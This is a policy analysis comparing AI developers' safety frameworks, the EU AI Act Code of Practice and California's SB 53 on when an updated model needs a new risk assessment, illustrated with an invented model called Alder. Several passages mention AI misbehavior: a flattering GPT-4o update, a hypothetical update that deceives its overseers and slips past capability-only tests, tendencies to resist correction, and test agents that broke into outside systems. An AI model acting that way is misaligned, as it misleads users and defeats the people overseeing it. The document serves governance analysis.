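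### OpenAI: a list and a six-month check

OpenAI has two frameworks with different triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its voluntary policy, applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability whose risks its existing safeguards report does not address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
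- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents used only inside the company
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as releasing the weights or allowing customers to fine-tune them, if its earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update or distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

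OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every model covered by the framework before release. It chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a dangerous level. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can ask for slower and more expensive testing, such as evaluations by human experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI uses automated tests because it releases models often, and running them costs much less than repeating the full investigation each time.

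The framework does not require these tests for every incremental update. An update needs them if it has a plausible chance of reaching a new danger level, for example because its gains are unexpectedly significant. The word "unexpectedly" is puzzling, because a large gain would be just as dangerous if OpenAI had predicted it. The general rule would presumably cover predicted gains too.

A footnote in OpenAI's framework covers models that the company distills, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores at lower numerical precision to save memory) from a model below its "High" danger level. These models ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their capability has increased significantly. OpenAI therefore judges any increase against its earlier finding about the parent model. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

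OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering GPT-4o update ten days after the date on this framework. None of the four examples would clearly have covered the update, because the fault was in the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. The framework deals only with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it was never meant to catch flattery. But a similar gap could affect severe risks, because an update might make a model more willing to deceive its users or help with an attack without making it more capable. Google's two-part test and Anthropic's early analysis of public models both begin with an increase in capability, so neither would clearly apply to such an update.

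OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a broader trigger. OpenAI published it on May 28, 2026 to explain how it meets its obligations under Californian and European law. For models subject to the EU AI Act, the company updates the safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Further post-training, a serious incident or a riskier use of the same model could all give it such grounds. This rule follows a European code of practice.

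For its most capable frontier models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code.

OpenAI's commitment is weaker than Anthropic's schedule, even though both use a six-month limit. Anthropic must publish a report whether or not its models have changed, while OpenAI must only decide whether an update is necessary. The exception for a forthcoming model makes sense if OpenAI would otherwise spend weeks reporting on a model it was about to replace. But the exception depends on a planned release, and the framework does not set a new deadline if that release is delayed. The older model may also remain in use after the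 new one is released.

OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. The results can show whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. OpenAI commits to running these tests only "from time to time", so releasing an update does not by itself require even a light test.

OpenAI may soon change its triggers again. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the framework's highest danger level for cyberattacks. OpenAI does not appear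 to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

Some of OpenAI's later proposals would start the checks well before release. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This duty would apply to a stage of training, whether or not the result counted as a new model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

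### How the triggers compare

| Framework | What makes a new assessment or report due | Baseline | Who decides | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months have passed, or a public model is "significantly more capable" | For the early analysis, all models whose relevant risks Anthropic has analyzed in public | Anthropic; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk assessments | Dates of reports, but not the capability judgment |
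| Google, version 3.1 | First external release of a frontier model, or a later version that meets both conditions | Last checkpoint to receive a full assessment | Google, without naming the decision-maker | First releases, but not decisions about later versions |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | A plausible chance of reaching a danger level that existing safeguards do not address | Existing reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group in unclear cases | Launches of frontier models and releases of weights, but not decisions about small updates |
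| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The basis for accepting the risks may no longer hold; OpenAI also checks every six months | Last update of the model's report, for the six-month check | OpenAI, without naming the decision-maker | Serious incidents that become public, but not the outcome of the six-month check |

Other developers use similar combinations of dates and judgments. Microsoft's 2025 framework called for a preliminary assessment at least every six months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and added tools. Amazon's 2025 framework called for another evaluation before any major update that could meaningfully improve a model's abilities. Microsoft's schedule applies even if nobody notices an improvement, while Amazon's rule requires someone to recognize in advance that an update is major. Outsiders would struggle to verify that either company follows its rule, because the companies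 run the tests internally.

Alder's developer would reach different results under these policies. Because the successor is a new frontier model, Google would fully assess it and OpenAI would run its automated tests. Anthropic would publish an early analysis of the successor only if it judged the model significantly more capable than those it had already analyzed. Anthropic's next Risk Report would cover the update, however small. Google would first check how much the update had improved the model, and OpenAI would have to test the updated model only if it had a plausible chance of reaching a new danger level.

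### Can anyone hold a company to a judgment?

In each of these frameworks, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the release needs more testing. If it finds that an update is materially more capable, it may face weeks of work and a delayed launch, so it has a reason to find otherwise. The old multiples gave employees less room to choose the result, but they did not remove this conflict of interest, because employees still had to estimate effective compute.

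Critics have raised related concerns about the newer policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, calls the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also expresses concern that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's 2025 version as clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified", and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". The last criticism concerns the sections on safeguards, which do not state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The rules on when to test have a similar weakness because they depend on undefined terms such as "significant".

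The companies reply that precise rules become outdated and can make testing worse. Anthropic found that its short deadline encouraged rushed evaluations and that nobody could reliably calculate the buffer behind its fourfold trigger. OpenAI can improve a model considerably without a major training run. GovAI's researchers accept part of this argument. They think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow.

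This reply is more convincing for compute multiples than for time limits. A model can become much more capable with little extra compute, but a six-month deadline applies however the developer improved it. If three months is too short for thorough work, a company can choose a longer period, as Anthropic did. Anthropic still has a fixed schedule, and OpenAI has a six-month check with exceptions. Google's framework sets no fixed interval for reassessing a released model.

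Precise triggers were also of limited use to outsiders, who learned about Anthropic's three-day delay only because the company disclosed it. Today an outsider can at least compare a company's marketing with its safety decisions. A developer that advertises an update as a major advance will find it hard to argue that the model's capabilities have not materially changed. However, Google could concede that they have changed and still decide under its second condition that the advance does not affect severe risks.

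Employees may have lost more than outsiders when Anthropic moved away from numerical thresholds. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them. Under the old policy, an employee with access to the training records could have pointed out that a model had passed the fourfold mark without a full test. Now the employee would have to argue that Anthropic was wrong to consider an improvement insignificant. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, also helps approve the risk assessments, but staff can report to other people, including a board member if the complaint concerns the officer.

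## When is an updated model still the same model under European law?

Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, an update by the original developer never creates a new model. The Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model, and everything the developer does to it afterwards as development of the same model. A code of practice still requires developers to reassess a model when its risks may have changed, whether or not it counts as new.

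### One pre-training run, one model

The European Commission's guidelines of July 18, 2025 use the term "foundational training run" for the large pre-training run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. Under the guidelines, later development by the same developer, or by somebody working on its behalf, continues the model's lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models", which the law firm Orrick summarizes as "never a new model". This applies both before and after the model goes on the market.

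The updated version of Alder, the invented model, is therefore still Alder, even if it is given a new name. The successor is a new model because it comes from a fresh pre-training run. But if another company had trained Alder further with the same 3×10^25 FLOP, the Commission would normally treat that company as the provider of a new model, because the training used more than a third of Alder's original compute.

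The Commission defines a model this broadly because developers distill models, merge their weights and store them at lower precision, often in several connected steps, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The definition also fits the Act's preamble, under which developers of models with systemic risk are to take measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". Alder's developer must keep its documentation current and assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. Because the update is the same model, the developer doesn't have to notify the Commission again or start a separate set of documents.

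The boundary is less clear if a developer resumes pre-training. Suppose Alder's developer trained the existing weights on another 50 trillion tokens, as many as in the original run. The more natural reading is that the result would still be Alder, because the guidelines set no upper limit on later development, although one could call the new training a second foundational run.

The lifecycle rule may also help developers of older models. According to the European Commission, developers whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act. Taken literally, the rule gives every later update of such a model the same deadline, however capable the update is.

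### The rule that the Commission dropped

The Commission had proposed a different rule three months earlier. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* distinguished between "distinct models" and "model versions". (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.) A fresh large pre-training run would always have produced a distinct model. A developer's changes to its own model could have done so too, if they used enough compute:

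- more than about 3×10^21 FLOP, for the documentation and copyright duties that apply to all general-purpose models
- more than about 3×10^24 FLOP, for the safety duties that apply to models with systemic risk

Each figure was a third of the compute threshold the AI Office then used for the category. At the higher figure, the AI Office would have presumed that the modification significantly changed the systemic risk. Any other model from the same pre-training run would have counted as a version.

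Alder's update used about nine times the higher figure, so the updated Alder would have been a distinct model. Its developer would have had to write separate documentation and carry out a separate risk assessment, even if the update had changed very little. The limits also did not increase for larger models. Alder's original post-training took 1.5×10^25 FLOP, so on a literal reading the finished Alder would have been a distinct model from its pre-trained base. An update using 10^24 FLOP would have produced a distinct model for the documentation and copyright duties, but for the safety duties the AI Office would not have presumed a significant change in risk, even if the update made Alder far more capable. The AI Office did say that a new version might need a new risk assessment, but it left the code of practice to specify when.

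The Commission does not appear to have explained why it dropped this test. In a footnote to the final guidelines, it explains why it raised the threshold for general-purpose models, but it includes no similar note about a developer's own modifications. The AI Office had warned in April that this part of the text was "especially likely to change". Between the two versions, the Commission consulted the public, EU governments and a pool of experts, any of whom may have objected.

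The guidelines suggest a likely reason. They keep a one-third test for outside companies because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large outside modification will change the risks, so someone else has to take responsibility for them. That argument doesn't apply to the original developer's own changes, because it knows what it is changing and already has duties for the model.

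One advantage of the April test was that a developer could not avoid it by calling a large update insignificant. But post-training compute is a poor guide to the effects of post-training, so the presumption would have covered some harmless updates and missed some important ones. Under the final approach, the developer has to judge the effects.

The 2025 guidelines still appear to be in force, and no revised text seems to have been published. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to July 18, 2026 in one passage and April 28, 2026 in another, but it describes the content of the 2025 version. The July date is probably a mistake, since it is exactly one year after the original date.

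The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that follows another definition risks a dispute.

### Light tests and full assessments

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) contains the rules on changes to models. Companies may show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the Code or by other adequate means. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

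Under the Code's glossary, one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In a risk assessment, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and their counterparts with few or no safeguards. In a comparison between models, it means a single version. Alder's update can therefore count as part of Alder in the risk assessment and still be compared with another version on its own.

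Measure 1.2 requires developers to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle. They must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose. The Code suggests basing these on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances (what a model's surroundings allow it to do, for example through tools). If Alder's developer chose to run light tests after every 25% increase in training compute, it would have to run a set while the update was still in training.

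A developer must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, therefore commits the developer to "specific trigger points" for both light and full evaluations. OpenAI's promise to run such evaluations "from time to time" is much less specific.

If the light tests, monitoring after release or reports of serious incidents raise concerns, the developer must widen its assessment or carry out a full one. In a full assessment it identifies the systemic risks, analyzes them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis must cover at least four risks:

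- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Full assessments take much more work than light tests. Testers must try to bring out at least as much of the model's ability as a malicious user could, and under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must usually test the model too. The developer may keep any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so if an update affected only Alder's hacking ability, it could reuse the earlier work on biological weapons.

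### When a changed model has to wait

A developer must complete a full assessment before first placing a model on the market, and again whenever Measure 7.6 requires it to update its model report. In this report, which goes to the AI Office, the developer describes its tests and safeguards and explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe this explanation has been "materially undermined".

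The Code gives five examples of such grounds. One is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, whether through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute. The others are a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, new evidence that the assessment was inaccurate, and the occurrence of a condition the developer said would invalidate its reasoning.

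The word "propensities" makes this rule broader than several of the companies' own triggers, which are set off by an increase in capability. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving users or resisting correction.

The developer normally has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the revision. But if the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that requires a revision, it must finish both the revision and the full assessment before making the change available on the market. This rule is the closest European equivalent to treating an update as a new model. As under the companies' own policies, the developer has a commercial reason to conclude that the change is immaterial.

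The AI Office can give a developer acting in good faith up to 15 extra business days to deliver the report, provided that the developer promptly sends an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The extension doesn't let the developer postpone the assessment itself.

Small changes that don't require an immediate update can still come up for review later. For each of its most capable models on the market, a developer must send the AI Office an updated report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months. There are three exceptions:

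- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk that the developer has identified.

The Code's first exception doesn't contain the word "materially", so it should no longer apply after even a modest improvement. OpenAI's version of the rule exempts a model whose capabilities have not materially changed. A developer could therefore skip the review after a series of minor updates under OpenAI's wording, but would need one of the other two exceptions to do so under the Code.

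### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the work for a model that poses no more risk than an earlier one. The earlier model, called a safe reference model, must normally have been fully assessed and found to pose acceptable risks, and the AI Office must have received its report. A model that went on the market before the chapter was published can serve as a reference without meeting these conditions. In either case, the developer must know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

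A model is then "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- After looking for systemic risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm.
- Its scores on all relevant light benchmarks are no higher than those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, to expect a material increase in the risk.

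The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. It must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

A model that meets these conditions does not need outside evaluators before release, and the developer does not have to give outside researchers free access afterwards. If the model meets them for every identified risk, the developer does not have to make the six-month update either. The developer also does not have to publish a summary of the model report, but must still send the AI Office a report explaining how the model meets the conditions.

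### Alder's update under the Code

The update added 40% to Alder's training compute, but no rule in the Code is based on that figure. The developer's duties depend on what the extra training did. The table shows four possibilities, assuming the original Alder has completed a full assessment and can serve as the reference.

| Effect of the update | Must the developer revise the report now? | Must the release wait? | Could the update be "similarly safe"? |
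|---|---|---|---|
| Translates novels better, with no effect on severe risks | Probably not | No | Yes, if the relevant benchmark scores are no higher |
| Finds and exploits software flaws much better | Yes | Yes, until the full assessment is complete | Not for cyberattacks, but possibly for other risks |
| Is no more capable but deceives its overseers more often | Yes, once the developer has grounds to believe it | Yes, if the developer finds out before release | Not for loss of control |
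| Refuses dangerous requests more reliably | Probably not | No | Yes, if nothing else makes it riskier |

The developer would still have to cover the better translator in its six-month review because the model's capabilities have changed. It could skip that review only if it showed that the updated model was similarly safe for every identified risk, or if it was preparing to release a more capable model within a month.

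The more deceptive version is the hardest to catch under the Code. Full evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, but light tests may be entirely automated. If those tests measured only capability, the developer might have no reason to suspect a problem and could release the update without a full assessment. OpenAI missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update in much the same way.

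The last row describes a safety fix that makes refusals more reliable. This is arguably a material change in the model's propensities, which the Code lists as one of the grounds for an update. But the change supports the developer's case that the risks are acceptable. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so holding back the safer version would make little sense.

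### Where the wording is weak

The glossary defines "appropriate" and "including", but not "materially". The developer can reduce this uncertainty in its model report, where it must list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. For example, Alder's developer might argue that the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable because Alder cannot break into a well-defended network without human help. If the updated model broke into such a network unaided in a test, the developer would have to revise the report. A vaguer condition, such as "a significant increase in cyber capability", would not reduce the uncertainty.

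The phrase "negligible margin of error" also has two possible meanings. It may mean that the benchmark must be precise enough for its error to be negligible, or that the developer may ignore any difference within the margin of error. Under the second reading, a developer would benefit from using a less precise test. If two models each answer about half of 400 questions correctly and their errors are independent, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. With 10,000 questions, the figure would be about 1.4 points. A developer using the smaller test could therefore dismiss a real gain of five points as noise. The requirement for a wide safety margin is a good argument against this reading, because it means that uncertainty should count against the exemption.

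The rule for older models is generous, since a developer may use one as a reference even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard. Perhaps Samwald and colleagues reasoned that a new model no more dangerous than those already in use adds little risk. By late 2026 the rule helps the leading developers less with their best models, which are far more capable than anything on sale in mid-2025, but it could still help with smaller and cheaper ones. It also favors established companies, because developers are presumed to know enough about their own models, while a newcomer relying on another company's model would need its weights and all the other information needed for a full assessment.

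A series of small updates could also weaken the exemption. Suppose Alder's developer releases five updates, each scoring three points higher than the last on a test of hacking ability, and treats each gain as negligible. The fifth update scores 15 points higher than the original model, a difference the developer could hardly have called negligible if it had compared the two directly. But the Code does not explicitly require the reference model to stay the same.

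The Code limits such a chain by requiring each update to complete the full assessment process, apart from any exempt parts, before it can become the reference for the next one. The AI Office must also have received a report on the update, so officials could compare all five reports and see the total gain. But each update could use the exemption from outside evaluation, so the assessment of the fifth might rest entirely on the developer's own tests. Requiring an outside evaluation of every reference model would close this gap.

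### Enforcement since August 2026

Little public evidence shows how signatories use these clauses. OpenAI has written the rules on updating reports into its framework, but no company appears to have said publicly that it relied on Appendix 2 for a particular release. Such reliance is hard to detect because, under the Code, developers send their justification to the AI Office and need not publish a summary for a similarly safe model.

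The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. The European Commission said that for the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a preference for technical discussions with companies, followed by the use of formal powers if the discussions fall short. Those powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

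The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

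The most serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests in the summer. The AI Office considered the documents the two companies had voluntarily handed over insufficient and sent them formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked how they had changed their risk assessments in response, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In early December it was still assessing both companies' replies. Formal investigations could begin that month or in January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

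Measure 7.6 lists serious incidents and near misses as grounds for updating a report, so the Commission could ask whether either company updated its reports after the break-ins and, if not, why it thought its earlier reasoning still held. But press accounts of the requests do not mention Measure 7.6 or Appendix 2, and the Commission does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether any change to a model was material.

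The lifecycle rule could also affect whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that the incidents raise this question because the Act exempts some research before a model goes on the market. If a tested version came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale, the Commission could argue that it was part of that model and therefore covered. The companies could reply that the exemption still protects the testing of an unreleased version.

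The AI Office would also need to check what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and several politicians and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. To check a claim that an update was similarly safe, for example, officials might have to run the benchmarks on both versions themselves. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

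## What does American law mean by a "substantially modified" model?

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define "substantially modified". The largest developers must explain how they apply the phrase to their own models, and no state agency has express power to define it.

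### What the report contains

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the report is due before the release or at the same time. Every frontier developer must include seven basic items, among them the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, and their results
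- how far outside evaluators took part
- what else it did for the model under its published safety framework

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A developer can put all this in a system card instead of writing a separate document.

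The duty is lighter than the European one. California doesn't prescribe tests for a modified model. The developer summarizes the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so it may have little to summarize if the framework didn't require a new assessment of the update. California also imposes no waiting period, so the developer can publish the report and the model at the same time. Under the European code of practice, a developer must complete a full assessment before making a deliberate change that undermines the case for a model's safety.

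### A phrase without a definition

The law does not define "substantially modified", "new" or "version", although it defines twelve other terms, including "affiliate" and "property". Instead, it requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it determines "when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

This instruction could mean that each company's own test settles what "substantially modified" means for its models. A company could then write a test that almost no update would meet, such as one requiring a tenfold increase in training compute. The instruction could also mean that a company only has to disclose its method, and a court can still find that the method is wrong.

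The second reading fits the text better. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so for them the phrase must have a meaning that doesn't depend on one. Courts must also construe the law liberally to further its purposes, one of which is to give the public timely and accurate information. Still, a judge might hesitate to penalize a company for following a test it had published and nobody had challenged.

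The law's rule for counting training compute refers to fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The word "other" implies that the Legislature considered fine-tuning a material modification. But it chose a different word, "substantially", for the reporting duty, and courts often presume that different words have different meanings. A developer could therefore argue that an ordinary fine-tune counts toward the compute total without requiring a report.

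California had already used a similar phrase in Assembly Bill 2013, a 2024 law that requires developers to document their training data when they release a generative AI system or a substantial modification to one. That law defines a substantial modification as any new version or update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. SB 53 opens with a summary of this duty but does not include the definition. A court could borrow the definition, or could conclude that the Legislature left it out deliberately.

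The law also doesn't specify which earlier version a developer should use for comparison. A developer could therefore avoid publishing a report by making a series of small updates, each compared only with the one before. The European code has the same weakness. The sensible baseline is the last version with a transparency report, because the report is meant to tell the public about the model now in use, but developers don't have to use that baseline.

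### Who could settle the meaning

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, so an authoritative interpretation of "substantially modified" would probably have to come from a court ruling in such a case. The law does not let the Attorney General issue regulations on the phrase. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, can make rules only about which federal incident-reporting standards developers may follow instead of the state's.

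The Department of Technology's annual review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department could presumably mention problems with "substantially modified" in its report, but the Legislature did not ask it to. The July 2025 draft let the Attorney General make rules, but only about the definition of a "large developer", so keeping that power (also described in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*) would not have solved this problem either.

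A large frontier developer that fails to publish a required report or to comply with its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company in this category, $1 million is just under 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so they have a duty to report on modified models but face no civil penalty under the act for ignoring it.

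These penalties give companies a reason to keep their tests vague. If a company promises a report whenever an update raises its score on a hacking benchmark by ten points, the Attorney General can enforce that promise, whereas the company would have more room to argue if it had promised a report after "significant" changes. A company can also revise its test, and it has 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. It might therefore loosen the test, release an update without a report, and publish the looser test a few weeks later. It is unclear whether the old or the new test applies in the meantime.

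### How the wording developed

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, instead sorted modified models by their relationship to an original. One draft would have required the developer of a "nonderivative" model to report safety incidents involving that model and any derivative version under the developer's control. The bill eventually included a compute threshold for fine-tuning as well. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would have let a new state office update the definition of a covered model from 2027 and required outside audits from 2028. SB 53 has no compute threshold for modifications, no such office and no audit requirement.

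The phrase "substantially modified" had a larger role in the July 2025 version of SB 53 than in the final law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers would have had to describe "in specific detail" how they determined when a model was modified enough to "conduct additional assessments" and publish a report. This wording would have linked a substantial modification to new testing as well as new paperwork. In the final law, the phrase governs only disclosures, and the developer describes how it "approaches" the question.

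That July, the bill's author also agreed to annual audits starting in 2030. The auditor would have had to identify any instance in which a company's protocol "has not been stated clearly enough to determine whether" the company had complied. This requirement would have directly addressed a vague test of substantial modification. By September the bill no longer required audits. In a later analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal among several concessions made in response to opposition.

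The same analysis describes the final penalties as much more lenient than those in SB 1047, and notes that SB 53's own maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. But the maximum rose for a company that misjudges an update. Under the July amendments, an unknowing violation that created no serious danger would have cost at most $10,000, and a first offender could have avoided the fine by publishing a missing report within 30 days of a notice from the Attorney General. The final law has no such grace period. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that it would impose "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", although $1 million is the maximum and the amount must reflect the severity of the violation.

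Neither committee analysis explains what "substantially modified" means. Both repeat the phrase when listing the bill's provisions, as does a later floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*. In its September synopsis, the committee refers more loosely to a report "for each released model". In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic said companies would publish the reports before deploying "powerful new models" and did not mention modified ones.

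Opponents also seem to have given the phrase little thought. In July the trade groups criticized several of the bill's definitions as vague, including those of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, but not "substantially modified". They wanted to drop the separate report for each new model and rely on existing model cards, with a high-level summary of the evaluations. They largely succeeded, since a system card now satisfies the duty. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected to reports on new or substantially modified models because it feared they would reveal business secrets and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Companies may have seen little reason to contest the phrase because they would be allowed to interpret it first.

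### New York and a possible federal standard

New York's RAISE Act has moved closer to California's law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. According to the California committee's September comparison, the original act had no equivalent of California's report on each deployed model, so developers would not have had to decide when an update needed one. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones.

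The amendments of March 2026 replaced much of this with provisions modeled on California's and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law so closely that the meaning of "substantially modified" will probably matter in New York too. New York may be better placed than California to settle that meaning, because the amended act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can reportedly issue regulations. The office could explain which updates need a report without waiting for a lawsuit.

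A federal law could displace both, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Department of Technology must also consider federal definitions of the three terms it reviews, and align with them where they suit SB 53's purposes. But a federal law might not be any clearer about updates. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed national transparency rules under which a developer would update a system card if the model was "substantially revised". When Anthropic described the same proposal shortly before SB 53 took effect, it used "substantially modified" instead. It explained neither phrase, and the switch suggests that it didn't regard either as a technical term.

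### How companies have filled the gap

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under the California law, but the document does not contain the phrase "substantially modified". Its main rule on revising a model's report applies only to models "that are subject to the EU AI Act".

OpenAI could reply that it sells its leading models in both places, so the European rule covers them in practice. But under that rule, OpenAI asks whether its reasons for accepting the model's risks still hold, which is a different question from whether the model has been substantially modified. An update could change a model thoroughly and leave those reasons intact. OpenAI's rule would then require no revision, even though Californians would be using what most people would call a substantially modified model.

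The passage on optional "lighter-touch" tests comes closest to a general rule, but OpenAI doesn't say what result would require an updated report. California requires OpenAI to describe when a model has been modified enough to need disclosures, and this passage doesn't seem to do that. The Attorney General could arguably treat the omission as a failure to publish a compliant framework, even if OpenAI never missed a report.

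Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains in place. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sets out tiers for evaluating a model's capabilities in these areas. The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic decides that a model has been substantially modified.

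Anthropic promises in its voluntary policy to publish an early risk analysis of a "significantly more capable" model. If only its separate compliance framework counts as its framework under SB 53, breaking that promise would not in itself violate the law. Google has a more definite rule for later versions, a two-condition test covering capability and risk, though even that depends on what Google considers material.

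### Two readings applied to Alder

The invented Alder becomes a frontier model in California only with its update, which raises a problem whatever "substantially" means. The developer might argue that the updated Alder is not new, because it is still Alder, and is not a modified version of an existing *frontier* model, because the original wasn't one. On that argument, no report would be due for the release that brought Alder under the law. A court would probably reject it and treat the updated Alder as a new frontier model, since it is the first version that meets the definition.

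The agent product uses the base release's weights, so it falls outside the law no matter how dangerous its tools make it. To compare the readings of "substantially modified", suppose every training run was twice as large. The base release then used 1.5×10^26 FLOP and is a frontier model. The update adds 6×10^25 FLOP, which is still 40% of the base release's compute.

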